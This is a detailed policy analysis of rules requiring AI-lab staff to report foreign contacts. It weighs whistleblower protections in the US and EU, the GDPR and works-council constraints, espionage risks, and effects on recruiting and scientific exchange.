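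The short conduct-based rule proposed earlier has the same problem. It requires a report when someone asks for unpublished information and gets it, which probably describes all three conversations. It also covers anyone who asks Nora to keep a contact secret, as a journalist might. Because the rule ignores nationality, it applies to American officials too. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money it collects in large cases, so an SEC investigator who asked Nora for documents could count as someone offering something in return for secrets.

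### Whom the law protects

| Law | Who has protection | Whom they may tell | What the company may not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower statute | Employees | A government or law-enforcement agency, or someone at the company who can act | Prevent the disclosure or retaliate |
| California's SB 53 | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company who can act | Prevent the disclosure or retaliate |
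| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone | SEC staff | Impede the communication |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Employees and contractors | US federal, state or local officials, or a lawyer, in confidence | Win a trade-secret claim over the disclosure |
| EU Whistleblowing Directive | Staff, contractors, applicants and former workers | The company, the authorities and sometimes the public | Hinder the report or retaliate |

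SB 53, California's 2025 AI safety law, forbids large developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risks. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee who reasonably believes her company has done so can report it to a government agency under the general statute. Nora could therefore safely take the false safety report to the state attorney general.

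SB 53 also protects warnings about dangers that break no law, but only if the danger could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. This protection covers only staff "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. The institute notes that a broad reading would include anyone who works on information security, while a narrow reading would include only part of the safety team. Contractors, who often test models for labs, have no protection under either statute.

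The statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1*, bars a developer from adopting or enforcing a policy that "prevents a covered employee from disclosing" such a danger. A duty to tell the company afterwards doesn't literally prevent disclosure, and courts don't appear to have decided whether deterring employees through fear of exposure counts as preventing it. The lab takes a bigger risk if it punishes Nora. Once she shows that a protected disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, but she could also sue for damages.

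The SEC's rule defines interference more broadly. In 2015 the commission fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for warning witnesses in internal investigations that they could face discipline if they discussed the matter with outsiders without its lawyers' approval. The SEC knew of no one the warning had silenced. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones, but it protects only communication with the SEC about possible securities violations. Nora could use it if the lab had repeated its false safety claim to investors.

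The trade-secret immunity Congress created in 2016 limits what a company can sue over, but doesn't forbid the company from requiring employees to report contacts. It applies when someone confidentially reports a suspected violation of law to a US official or a lawyer. It doesn't cover disclosures to EU officials or newspapers.

Europe's protections are wider, but they may not cover Nora. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Whistleblowing Directive to reports of breaches of the act (the text is reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*). Koivula and Koch write in a guide to the directive that explicit protection for such reports begins on 2 August 2026. But the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin group that supports insiders at AI companies, says that protection against retaliation is for people whose contracts fall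 under EU law. If Nora and a colleague in the lab's Dublin office made the same report, the directive might protect only the colleague.

The AI Office offers Nora confidentiality through an encrypted reporting tool and limits on who can read the reports, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. That would help her little if her employer's rules required her to disclose the contact.

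US law therefore gives Nora little protection for talking to her three contacts. She could argue that the AI Office is a "government agency" under California's general statute, but SB 53 doesn't list foreign regulators as recipients, and neither law mentions journalists or outside researchers. A lab could probably require her to report all three contacts without breaking whistleblower law. It would face more legal risk if the rule also covered American officials. The reason to exempt the foreign contacts is mainly practical, since people who must identify themselves will report fewer hazards to the lab or anyone else.

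### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would add federal protection, but it does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with two fellow Republicans and three Democrats, and it went to the Senate's health and labour committee (US Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025).

The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026) showed only one enacted law on 3 August, and it was a different one.

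In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). The House passed its own defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate's version failed to reach the floor, and POGO (2026), a government watchdog group, said in September that negotiations between the chambers might start from the committee's text alone. It is unclear whether the amendment will survive.

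The bill would protect an employee who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. It would also protect reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, so it could help an employee who warns that her lab is vulnerable to foreign spies. But it is written mainly for reports to US authorities and within the company, and would probably do little to protect Nora's conversations abroad.

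### OpenAI's exit agreements and later policies

In 2024 OpenAI was asking departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, or risk losing their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, risking nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements had also restricted staff from talking to regulators. OpenAI replied that its policy protected staff who made protected disclosures and that it had removed the non-disparagement terms, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reported.

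The current policy is much clearer. OpenAI (2026) tells staff that they are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" and do not have to tell the company first. These authorities include any "national, federal, state or local agency" that enforces laws, which could be read to cover foreign regulators. AIWI called it the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy at any frontier AI company and found that it at least partly addressed eight of the group's 13 recommendations.

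The promise about advance notice would not solve Nora's problem, because a contact-reporting rule could still require notice afterwards. OpenAI's policy also lists media leaks and undisclosed relationships as examples of misconduct, but its European appendix allows public disclosure, including to the media, in limited circumstances, such as when authorities have failed to act in time or danger is imminent.

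Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025). It still had no public whistleblower policy in November 2025, according to the institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), but it told the institute that it planned to share more. The Information later reported that OpenAI's new policy followed similar steps from Anthropic, and that both companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets.

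Better policies don't guarantee that managers listen. In *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) relay a *New York Times* report that staff had warned OpenAI's executives about lax supervision of model tests, and that the executives dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases. Employees who expect that response are more likely to take their concerns outside the company.

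### Could a spy use the exemption?

Security staff can reply that a spy may pose as someone an exemption would cover. In 2023 US and South Korean agencies warned that North Korean hackers were impersonating journalists, academics and think-tank researchers to get information from experts. Some spies have been real journalists, such as Richard Sorge, who reported from Tokyo for German newspapers while spying for the Soviet Union.

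The risk differs among Nora's three contacts. She can reach the AI Office through its official website, which a spy would find hard to fake. If a supposed official approaches her first, she can call back on the office's published number. A newspaper can confirm that it employs a journalist, but not that he works only for it. The researcher is the hardest to check, because anyone can take an interest in AI safety, and an honest conversation about a hazard may involve details of how the model works.

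An exemption would only slightly reduce the lab's chance of hearing about a recruiter who approaches many employees. In the earlier example, 20 employees each had a 10% chance of reporting a front company, so the lab had an 88% chance of hearing about it. If two of them stay silent because they have discussed a safety concern with the recruiter, the chance falls to 85%.

An exemption for whistleblowers could do more harm when a recruiter poses as a safety researcher and targets one worried employee. But without an exemption, the employee would have to report herself for discussing the company's secrets, so she would probably stay silent anyway. The lab has a better chance of hearing from her if she can report a suspicious request without explaining how the conversation began.

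### Wording an exemption

A lab could add this to the short rule, alongside the exception for talk about pay and organising:

> You don't have to report contact with a regulator, legislator, court or law-enforcement body in any country where we sell our products, either before or after it happens, if it concerns a possible breach of the law or a danger to the public. The same applies to contact with a lawyer or whistleblower-support group about such a concern, to conversations about it with journalists or outside researchers, and to any other disclosure the law protects. You don't have to disclose an award from a government whistleblower programme. You never have to tell us you are relying on this paragraph, and nobody may ask. If anyone else offers you money, threatens you, or asks for model weights, source code or a way around our security, you must report that, but your report should leave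 out anything that would reveal a concern you have raised. This paragraph doesn't change what you may share.

Nora would have nothing to report from her three conversations. If the Montreal researcher later offered her $5,000 for source code, she would report the offer without mentioning the virus.

Limiting the exemption to countries where the lab sells its products stops a hostile state from using one of its own ministries as a loophole. The limit would exclude some honest disclosures, but the clause about legal protection would still cover any that the law protects.

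The last two sentences keep the reporting rule separate from the confidentiality agreement. The lab could still discipline Nora for giving a journalist trade secrets if no law protected her, but it couldn't dismiss her just for not reporting that they had talked. Some managers will dislike losing an easy way to discover leaks.

The lab also has to check its other forms for conflicts with the whistleblower exemption. If staff certify every year that they have "reported all foreign contacts", Nora must either lie or reveal that she left something out. She could honestly sign a statement that she had reported everything the policy requires. A box marked "I have withheld a contact under the whistleblower exemption" would also reveal the omission.

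### Who reads the reports

Even a well-worded exemption won't reassure staff if the people who read contact reports also investigate leaks. Under OpenAI's policy, the security team is among those that may lead investigations of misconduct, which includes media leaks. If contact reports went to the same team, an investigator could respond to a damaging article by searching the reports for anyone who knew a journalist. An employee who had reported a friendship with a journalist would become a suspect, while the real source might not appear in the reports.

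Executives have used security staff to try to identify whistleblowers. In 2016 Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, asked the bank's security team to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising a senior hire. British regulators fined him about £642,000 in 2018, and New York's financial regulator fined the bank $15 million. The SEC has also treated trying to identify a whistleblower as interference. In 2017 the bank HomeStreet settled charges that included trying to find out who had contacted the commission.

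Legal departments are not an ideal alternative for receiving contact reports. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised OpenAI's earlier channels for running through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against a complaint. An outside law firm or an ombudsman who answers to the board could receive the reports instead. The recipient would give the security team the front company's name, its email addresses and what it asked for, but would withhold the employee's name unless she agreed to share it or faced immediate danger. The security team could still link similar approaches to different employees.

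This arrangement would also help the lab in court. If it dismissed Nora for poor work, it could show that the managers responsible had never seen her contact reports. Without that separation, she could argue that they knew about her disclosure and invented another reason to dismiss her. Outsiders already struggle to judge such disputes. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said her departure had nothing to do with her concerns.

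A lab that sends contact reports to a separate recipient also needs a written ban on using them to find out who spoke to a regulator, journalist or researcher. Security staff may object that they can't tell at first whether a leak went to a newspaper or a foreign state. The lab could therefore allow a search of the reports when there is evidence that someone took model weights or source code, if an outside lawyer approves the search and records what the team looked for. If the search turned up a conversation covered by the ban, the lawyer would keep it from the employee's managers.

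## Data protection law in Europe

Frontier labs employ staff in London, Dublin, Paris, Munich and Zurich, so a reporting rule written in San Francisco for all employees also has to comply with European privacy law. The main law is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016). A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

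Suppose Felix, an engineer in a lab's Munich office, writes on his contact form, "I am dating a Chinese diplomat's son." The son, Jun, is a student in Munich. Felix's answer contains personal data about himself, Jun and Jun's father, and the GDPR gives all three rights over it. Because the form belongs to an office in the EU, the regulation would apply even if Jun were an American living in Boston.

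### The legal ground

The GDPR allows a company to collect personal data only on one of six legal grounds. Consent is the most familiar, but it has to be freely given, and European regulators doubt that employees are usually free to refuse their employer. If the lab can dismiss Felix for not reporting, his consent isn't free. He could also withdraw it at any time, and he can't consent on Jun's behalf.

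The lab could write the duty into Felix's contract and argue that it needs the data to perform that contract. But the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that such data must be objectively indispensable to the contract, and Felix can write code without the lab knowing about Jun. A legal obligation is another ground for collecting the data, but it must come from EU or national law, so neither SEAD 3 nor a future act of Congress would count.

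That leaves the lab's "legitimate interests", which involve a test in three steps:

1. The lab has a lawful and genuine interest. Preventing the theft of its secrets easily qualifies.
2. It needs the data for that purpose, and nothing less intrusive would work about as well.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned don't outweigh its own.

A broad rule would be hard to justify at the second step, because the lab would again lack evidence that lists of friends and partners help identify spies. The third step depends on what Felix could reasonably expect, how private the facts are, who reads them and what might happen to him as a result. The lab has a respectable argument for asking about a tie to a foreign official if Felix can copy the weights of an unreleased model, but it would probably lose if he runs the payroll. Felix and Jun may each object on grounds particular to their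 situation, and the lab would then have to show compelling reasons for keeping the data.

### What one sentence reveals

Article 9 of the GDPR bans the use of "special categories" of data unless an exception applies in addition to an ordinary legal ground. These categories include ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, health, sex life and sexual orientation.

Felix's sentence reveals that he and Jun are in a same-sex relationship. "Chinese" is a nationality, which isn't on the list, though in context it may also reveal ethnic origin. The father's job might suggest his politics, but less strongly.

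The Court of Justice interprets these categories broadly. In 2022 it considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required the head of a publicly funded body to declare his interests, including the name of his spouse or partner, for publication online. The court ruled that a partner's name was special-category data because readers could infer someone's sexual orientation from it. Publication is more intrusive than a confidential file, but the reasoning about names would also apply to a lab's form.

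Article 9 has no exception for legitimate interests. It has one for explicit consent, but this has the same problem as ordinary consent. Another covers data that an employer needs to meet its obligations or exercise its rights under employment law, but only if EU law, national law or a collective agreement authorises the processing. Other exceptions cover legal claims and a "substantial public interest" laid down in law. None of these clearly allows a private company to require its engineers to report whom they are dating.

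Felix's own data is easier to record lawfully under a voluntary scheme. If he asks the security team for help because someone has threatened to expose his relationship, he can probably give valid consent to a record of it. Jun still hasn't consented, so the officer should record the threat but not the relationship.

### Employers who kept files

The best-known fine for keeping files on employees' private lives went to the clothing retailer H&M. In October 2020, Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined it €35.3 million over a service centre in Nuremberg, according to *Hamburg Commissioner Fines H&M 35.3 Million Euro for Data Protection Violations* (2020), published by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. H&M had recorded details of several hundred employees' private lives since at least 2014.

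H&M managers took notes when staff returned from holiday or sick leave, and after casual conversations on the office floor. Hunton Privacy Blog (2020) reported that the notes covered symptoms and diagnoses, family problems and religious beliefs, and that up to 50 managers could read them. The company used the notes to build profiles for employment decisions, according to the Associated Press (2020). The notes came to light when a security breach in October 2019 opened the data to the whole company for several hours, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Fine issued against H&M for data protection violations* (2020).

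The German broadcaster DW described the fine as Germany's largest under the GDPR at the time, and Europe's second largest. It might have been larger, since the regulator gave H&M credit for apologising and agreeing to pay staff considerable compensation, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Hamburg's DPA slaps €35 million fine on Hennes & Mauritz*.

A lab that told its staff about a reporting rule, and used the answers only to prevent espionage, would be in a much better legal position than H&M. But H&M's notes contained the kind of information a broad contact file would hold. The lab's conduct would be more like H&M's if a manager consulted the file before deciding on a promotion.

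A smaller case shows that employers are not much safer when employees supplied the facts themselves. In 2023 Berlin's regulator fined a company €215,000 over a list it had made to help decide which staff to dismiss during their probation. The list included who was in psychotherapy and who wanted to start a works council. Many of the employees listed had told the company these things so that it could plan their shifts.

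### What the lab owes Jun

Although Jun has never dealt with the lab, it must normally tell him within a month that it holds data about him, why, and where it got the data. Under California's privacy law, he would have to ask for this information first. Jun could therefore receive a letter from the lab saying that his boyfriend had reported him. Staff who expected such letters would have another reason not to report their contacts.

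The lab need not notify a reported contact if doing so would seriously impair the purpose of collecting the data. That exemption suits a suspicious contact, such as a recruiter, because a letter would warn him that the lab had noticed him. It is much harder to claim for Jun, whom nobody suspects. A lab that claimed the exemption for every partner and friend would have to explain how telling harmless people would damage its security. It would also have to protect them in other ways, for example by publishing a notice about the scheme.

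Jun can also ask for a copy of what the lab holds about him, and the lab normally has a month to reply. The lab can remove material that would infringe other people's rights or expose trade secrets. German law also lets a company withhold information that must stay secret because of someone else's overriding interests, which could protect Felix if he had reported a threat in confidence.

An intelligence officer could use the same right to find out whether a lab had noticed him. The lab could refuse if it showed that the request was abusive, but this is fairly hard to do. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026) allows a company to refuse a request made solely to claim compensation afterwards. The March ruling concerned an Austrian resident who signed up for a German optician's newsletter and asked for his data 13 days later. The law firm HSF Kramer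 notes that even a first request can be abusive, but that the company has to prove the person's intent. A lab could rarely prove that a stranger worked for a foreign service, and he might infer from a refusal that the lab had a file on him.

The GDPR also restricts the records that private organisations can keep about people's criminal offences, and British law expressly extends this to alleged offences. A lab's reporting form should therefore ask what the contact said or offered, not whether the employee thinks the contact is a spy.

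### Assessing the risks and deleting reports

A lab must assess the risks in writing before it starts processing data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Regulators usually consider the risk high if the processing has two features such as sensitive data and people in a weak position, which includes employees, and a file of reported contacts has both. If the lab can't reduce the risk, it must consult the regulator before starting.

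The GDPR sets no fixed period for keeping reports, but a company must delete personal data, or make it anonymous, once it no longer needs to identify anyone. This could prevent a lab from linking approaches that happen two years apart. The lab can avoid much of this problem by separating personal information from information about companies, which the GDPR doesn't protect. It could delete an employee's name after six months and keep the front company's name, its web domain and the wording of its offer for years. This wouldn't work for a recruiter who used only his own name.

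### Sending reports to the United States

If a security officer in San Francisco opens Felix's form on a server in Dublin, the lab has transferred Felix's data to the United States and needs a legal basis for the transfer too. The simplest is the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, a 2023 arrangement under which American companies certify that they will follow certain privacy rules. The lab's certification must cover employee data. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the framework in September 2025, and the French politician who brought it appealed. Without the framework, a lab could use standard contract clauses approved by the European Commission.

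Passing the report on to the FBI is harder. Under the GDPR, a foreign court order or agency demand isn't a sufficient basis for the transfer unless an international agreement supports it, although the lab may find another basis. An important public interest can be one, but American national security isn't enough on its own because EU or national law has to recognise the interest. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, reaffirms this requirement.

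If a US lab received a subpoena for Felix's report, American law could require it to disclose the report even though European law prohibited this. The lab can make this conflict less likely by having a European officer hold the reports and send only the details of the approach to San Francisco. The parent company might still have to produce the full file if a US court decided that the company controlled it.

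### German works councils

In Germany the lab may also have to negotiate the rule with a works council, which employees can elect in any workplace with at least five permanent staff. The council has a say over rules of conduct, staff questionnaires and technology that can monitor behaviour. If the Munich office has a council and the lab introduces a reporting form without the council's agreement, employees generally don't have to comply. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides.

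Two German cases involved American companies whose workplace rules also came before American courts or the US labour board. In 2005 a labour appeals court in Düsseldorf struck down Walmart's restrictions on romances between employees because they violated personal rights under the German constitution. In 2008 the Federal Labour Court held that Honeywell's works council had a say in how staff were to report breaches of the company's code of conduct, and that US rules requiring such a code did not remove the council's rights. A federal reporting law for American labs would therefore leave the Munich council's role intact.

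An agreement with the works council can provide the authorisation that Article 9 of the GDPR requires, but it can't lower the GDPR's standards. The Court of Justice confirmed this in December 2024, in a case about a German company that had sent employee data to its US parent to test personnel software. The following year, Germany's Federal Labour Court awarded €200 to the employee who had sued, because the company had sent more data than its works agreement allowed, including his marital status and tax number. A single award of this size is small, but a lab might face hundreds of similar claims.

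A reporting rule is also harder to enforce in Germany than in California. German employees normally gain protection against unjustified dismissal after six months, except in very small workplaces. German courts have long allowed job applicants to lie when an employer asks something it has no right to ask. If the question about partners was unlawful, the lab might be unable to punish a false answer.

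### Bărbulescu and the checking of answers

A lab might look through Felix's messages to check whether he had left someone out. The leading case on this is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2017. Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer in Bucharest, had set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company recorded his messages for about a week in 2007 and confronted him with a 45-page transcript, which included exchanges with his brother and his fiancée about his health and sex life. It then dismissed him for personal use of company equipment.

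The court ruled by 11 votes to 6 that Romania's courts had failed to protect his private life. It told national courts to consider:

- whether the employer gave clear notice of the monitoring in advance;
- how far the monitoring went, including whether the employer read the content of messages;
- whether the employer had legitimate reasons, which must be weightier for reading content;
- whether a less intrusive method was available;
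- what the consequences were for the employee;
- whether there were adequate safeguards.

The Bărbulescu judgment didn't concern reporting duties, and asking Felix a question is less intrusive than secretly reading his messages. Still, a court would probably weigh similar factors if he lost his job over his answer. A general ban on private use of company laptops wouldn't entitle the lab to read his chats with Jun, since Bărbulescu's employer had such a ban and the court still found a violation.

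The court gives employers more leeway when they have specific evidence of wrongdoing. In 2019 it accepted hidden cameras in a Spanish supermarket whose manager had found large losses and reasonably suspected staff of theft. A lab that discovered somebody had copied its weights could therefore justify much closer scrutiny of a few people than it could in a routine check on everyone's friendships.

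### Britain and Switzerland

The convention that the court applies also binds Britain and Switzerland, which are outside the EU and have their own data protection laws.

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, as the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), and has since amended it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created a list of "recognised" legitimate interests, which includes safeguarding national security and preventing crime. A company that needs data for one of these purposes can skip the balancing step. Obtaining trade secrets for a foreign power has been a specific crime in Britain since 2023, so a lab in London could plausibly rely on the list to collect reports of suspicious approaches. The lab would still have to show that it needed the data, and the Act does not make that easier to show for the names of employees' friends.

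The British act didn't remove the extra protection for facts about sex life or ethnic origin. Britain has a broad exemption from data protection rules where national security requires it, and a minister can certify that the exemption applies. A lab working closely with the British government might be able to use this exemption, but one acting on its own would have trouble showing that national security required a question about Jun.

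Unlike the GDPR, Swiss law generally lets a private company process personal data unless this unlawfully violates someone's personality rights. The rules are stricter for employers, who under the Code of Obligations may handle data about an employee only if it concerns the employee's suitability for the job or is necessary for the employment contract. Individuals responsible for certain deliberate breaches of Swiss law, such as giving false information in reply to an access request, can be fined up to 250,000 francs. A security officer who gathered statements in Zurich at the FBI's request could also risk prosecution for a separate crime, performing official acts for a foreign state without permission.

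### Changes under discussion in the EU

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. National governments agreed their position in the Council on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against it. Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Parliament expects to settle its own position in February. The package has not yet changed the GDPR.

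The Commission proposal that matters most for contact reports would let companies refuse people access to their files if they ask for purposes other than protecting their data. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the proposals to four past workplace cases. In one, six Uber drivers had used access requests to find out how the company's software affected their work, and an Amsterdam court largely supported them in 2023. The study concluded that such outcomes would become harder to achieve, because an employer could object that a worker was really gathering evidence for a dispute.

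An engineer who lost a project after filing a contact report would be using her right to see the file for a purpose other than data protection, since she would want it mainly to challenge the decision. The EU's data protection authorities oppose the part of the plan that would let such a purpose help define abuse of the right, according to EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*. Under the Council of the EU's June draft, the test is whether the company can demonstrate an abusive intention. But one of the draft's examples is a request meant to "adversely affect a judicial procedure", which employers might cite against staff who sue them.

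Other changes would help a lab very little. The June draft would exempt some small businesses from telling people how their data is used, but the exemption specifically excludes employment. The draft would also replace national lists of processing that needs a risk assessment with a single EU list, which seems likely to include files on employees' relationships.

The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, which could have made it easier to send reports to California with codes in place of names. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council rejected that change. The Court of Justice has already accepted that coded data may not be personal for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. But a parent company that can order its Munich office to reveal the names would struggle to use that argument.

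### The version likeliest to survive

A rule that required all staff to list their foreign friends and partners would probably be unlawful in most of these countries. It would collect special category data about people nobody suspects, and the lab would struggle to show that it needs that data.

The short conduct-based rule is the most likely to comply with European data protection law. Felix would have nothing to report about Jun, who hasn't asked for anything and doesn't work for a government. If Jun's father offered Felix a paid post at a Chinese ministry, Felix would report the offer and the father's position, but he could leave out how they met. The lab would need to add the whistleblower exemption, keep the full reports with a European officer and, if it has a works council, get the council's agreement.

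A stricter duty for people who can copy the weights might also be lawful if worded carefully. The lab could ask them whether they have "a close personal connection to someone who works for a foreign government", and for the name of the government and the person's role, while telling them not to say whether the person is a friend, a relative or a lover. Some risk would remain, because a security officer might guess the relationship. To cover Jun, the lab would have to extend the question to officials' children and then defend collecting information about people who hold no government post. Otherwise, it might not learn that Felix could be pressured through Jun until someone tried.

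## Effects on recruiting, retention and scientific exchange

Opponents of a reporting duty predict that foreign-born researchers will leave US labs, or never join them, if employers treat their families and friends as a security problem. Supporters expect researchers to accept a modest duty, as people already do at defence contractors, chipmakers and national laboratories. A researcher might also keep her job but stop going to conferences and stop answering old classmates' messages, which wouldn't show up in a lab's hiring figures.

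The supporters' comparison is strongest for chipmakers. Just Security points out that semiconductor firms have employed foreign staff under export-control plans for decades, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported in 2020 that about 40% of high-skilled US semiconductor workers were born abroad. But those plans restrict which technology employees may see, and don't usually require them to report personal contacts. Defence contractors are a weaker precedent because nearly all clearance holders are US citizens, so their experience doesn't show how people on visas would react. Nobody has counted the people who avoided these industries because of the rules.

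### Who works where

CSET's often-quoted figure that 70% of leading US AI researchers are foreign-born or foreign-educated is based on 217 people who ranked highest by number of papers or by citations between 2010 and 2021. Fifty came from China and 14 from India. About 74% held university posts while publishing this work, and most were late in their careers or retired, so they are a poor sample of frontier lab staff.

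The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, is more recent and much larger. It covers more than 10,000 authors with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the field's most selective, and defines origin by where each author earned a first degree.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who work in the US | 46% | 34% |
| Researchers who work in China | 27% | 41% |
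| Researchers with a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| China-educated researchers who work in China | 57% | 69% |

Since 69% of China-educated researchers work in China, at most 31% can work in the United States. Just Security's figure of 72% at US institutions therefore can't be correct, at least for this group. In an earlier edition of the same study, the US share was only 56% in 2019.

US institutions still depend heavily on these researchers. VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI* reported that in 2022, 38% of top US-based AI researchers had a first degree from China, and the Carnegie Endowment found that the share had since risen by four percentage points. Brookings notes that counting by first degree misses people who grew up in China but went to university in America.

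Figures for individual labs are scarcer. *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports *The Economist*'s finding that 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one Chinese degree. A leaked list suggested that half of the original team at Meta's superintelligence lab came from China. A reporting rule may therefore affect a much larger share of staff at some labs than at others.

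### Who leaves and who never comes

No known study measures how contact reporting affects an AI lab's hiring or research. The closest evidence concerns university scientists during and after the China Initiative, when the government was investigating undisclosed foreign ties.

In *Caught in the crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues used the institutions listed on more than 200 million scientific papers to track when scientists of Chinese descent left the United States. Departures rose by 75% after the China Initiative began in 2018, and two-thirds of those who left went to China, according to a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford research centre. Most China-born scientists in the United States still intended to stay. The initiative may account for only part of the rise, which coincided with the pandemic and with better jobs in China.

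The same researchers surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent and found that 61% had considered leaving the country and 45% were avoiding federal grant applications. China Daily (2023), a Chinese state newspaper, reported that the survey was done for the Asian American Scholar Forum. People who were already worried may have been more likely to respond. The 61% measures unhappiness and can't be used to forecast resignations, because far more people consider emigrating than do it.

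A separate national survey found that the wish to leave was concentrated among graduate students and postdocs on temporary visas, according to Diverse: Issues In Higher Education. Labs will want to hire these people in a few years.

The best evidence on AI researchers themselves is more reassuring. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) used a sample of 2019 NeurIPS authors and checked where the 100 China-educated researchers at US institutions worked six years later. Eighty-seven were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. That is close to the long-run stay rate of about 90% for Chinese researchers who come to the US for a PhD, even though this group had lived through the China Initiative, visa delays and device searches at the border.

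With only 100 people, the true rate of leaving could plausibly be from 8% to 21%. Even a few departures can matter a great deal. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models. But Yang doesn't seem to have left out of fear. His PhD supervisor recalled him saying he would regret it for life if he didn't try to start his own company, according to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026).

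The United States seems to be losing more people before they arrive. The Carnegie Endowment reports that more researchers are staying in China, probably because of a booming job market there and tighter US visa rules. A lab's reporting requirement would be a minor factor by comparison, but it could still matter to someone choosing between similar offers in San Francisco and Beijing, especially if she sees it as a sign of how the lab will treat her.

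### Staying but talking less

The closest parallel to a reporting duty is a campaign by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of US medical research. In 2018 the NIH began asking universities about scientists who had failed to disclose foreign support. By July 2021 it had looked into at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and about 90% of the cases involved China.

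Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, studied the much larger group who had reason to worry. They compared 35,140 senior life scientists who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014 to 78,086 who had worked only with people in other foreign countries, and measured how the gap between the groups changed after 2018. They adjusted for earlier productivity and for whether a scientist was probably Asian.

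The scientists with Chinese collaborators published about 2% fewer biomedical papers than expected from the comparison group, and their citations fell by about 10%. The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, and collaborations with other countries didn't make up for it. These scientists were somewhat more likely to move abroad, but too few did to explain the decline, so most of it was in the work of those who stayed.

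Citations may have fallen because other scientists became reluctant to cite the research, rather than because the research got worse. China's pandemic restrictions could also have disrupted joint work after 2019. Still, the decline was larger in fields that relied more on NIH money and on Chinese partners, as one would expect if the investigations were partly responsible.

The team also interviewed 12 scientists. Some said it was risky to keep working with China while holding US grants, because any mistake in reporting might bring intense scrutiny. Several had lost access to equipment or to a source of good graduate students. Those of Chinese heritage felt the effect more strongly.

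The decline was no worse at universities with publicly reported investigations than at others, which may be the most worrying result for a lab. People seem to have reacted to the general climate as much as to anything their own employer did. An unfair dismissal at one lab could therefore harm another lab that treats its staff well.

### From investigations to an employer's form

Surveys taken after the China Initiative probably overstate the effects of a lab's reporting requirement, since a lab can't imprison anyone. The NIH study is a better guide because scientists in those cases mostly risked losing their funding or jobs, and only rarely a criminal investigation. But the NIH investigations ran at the same time as the China Initiative, so the study can't separate fear of losing a grant from fear of prosecution.

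AI researchers also depend less on one institution. A biologist whom the NIH distrusts may have no other funder of that size, but an engineer who dislikes one lab's rule can apply to another lab, and is more likely to do that than to emigrate.

Evidence about lost scientific exchange is harder to apply to frontier labs. Universities want their scientists to publish with outsiders, but frontier labs already restrict this, so we can infer little about labs from a 10% fall in citations. A lab may even want its staff to talk less to outsiders, since careless talk is one way that training methods leak. A reporting requirement does harm when staff also avoid conversations that would reveal nothing secret, such as discussing a published paper or advising a student who might later apply for a job.

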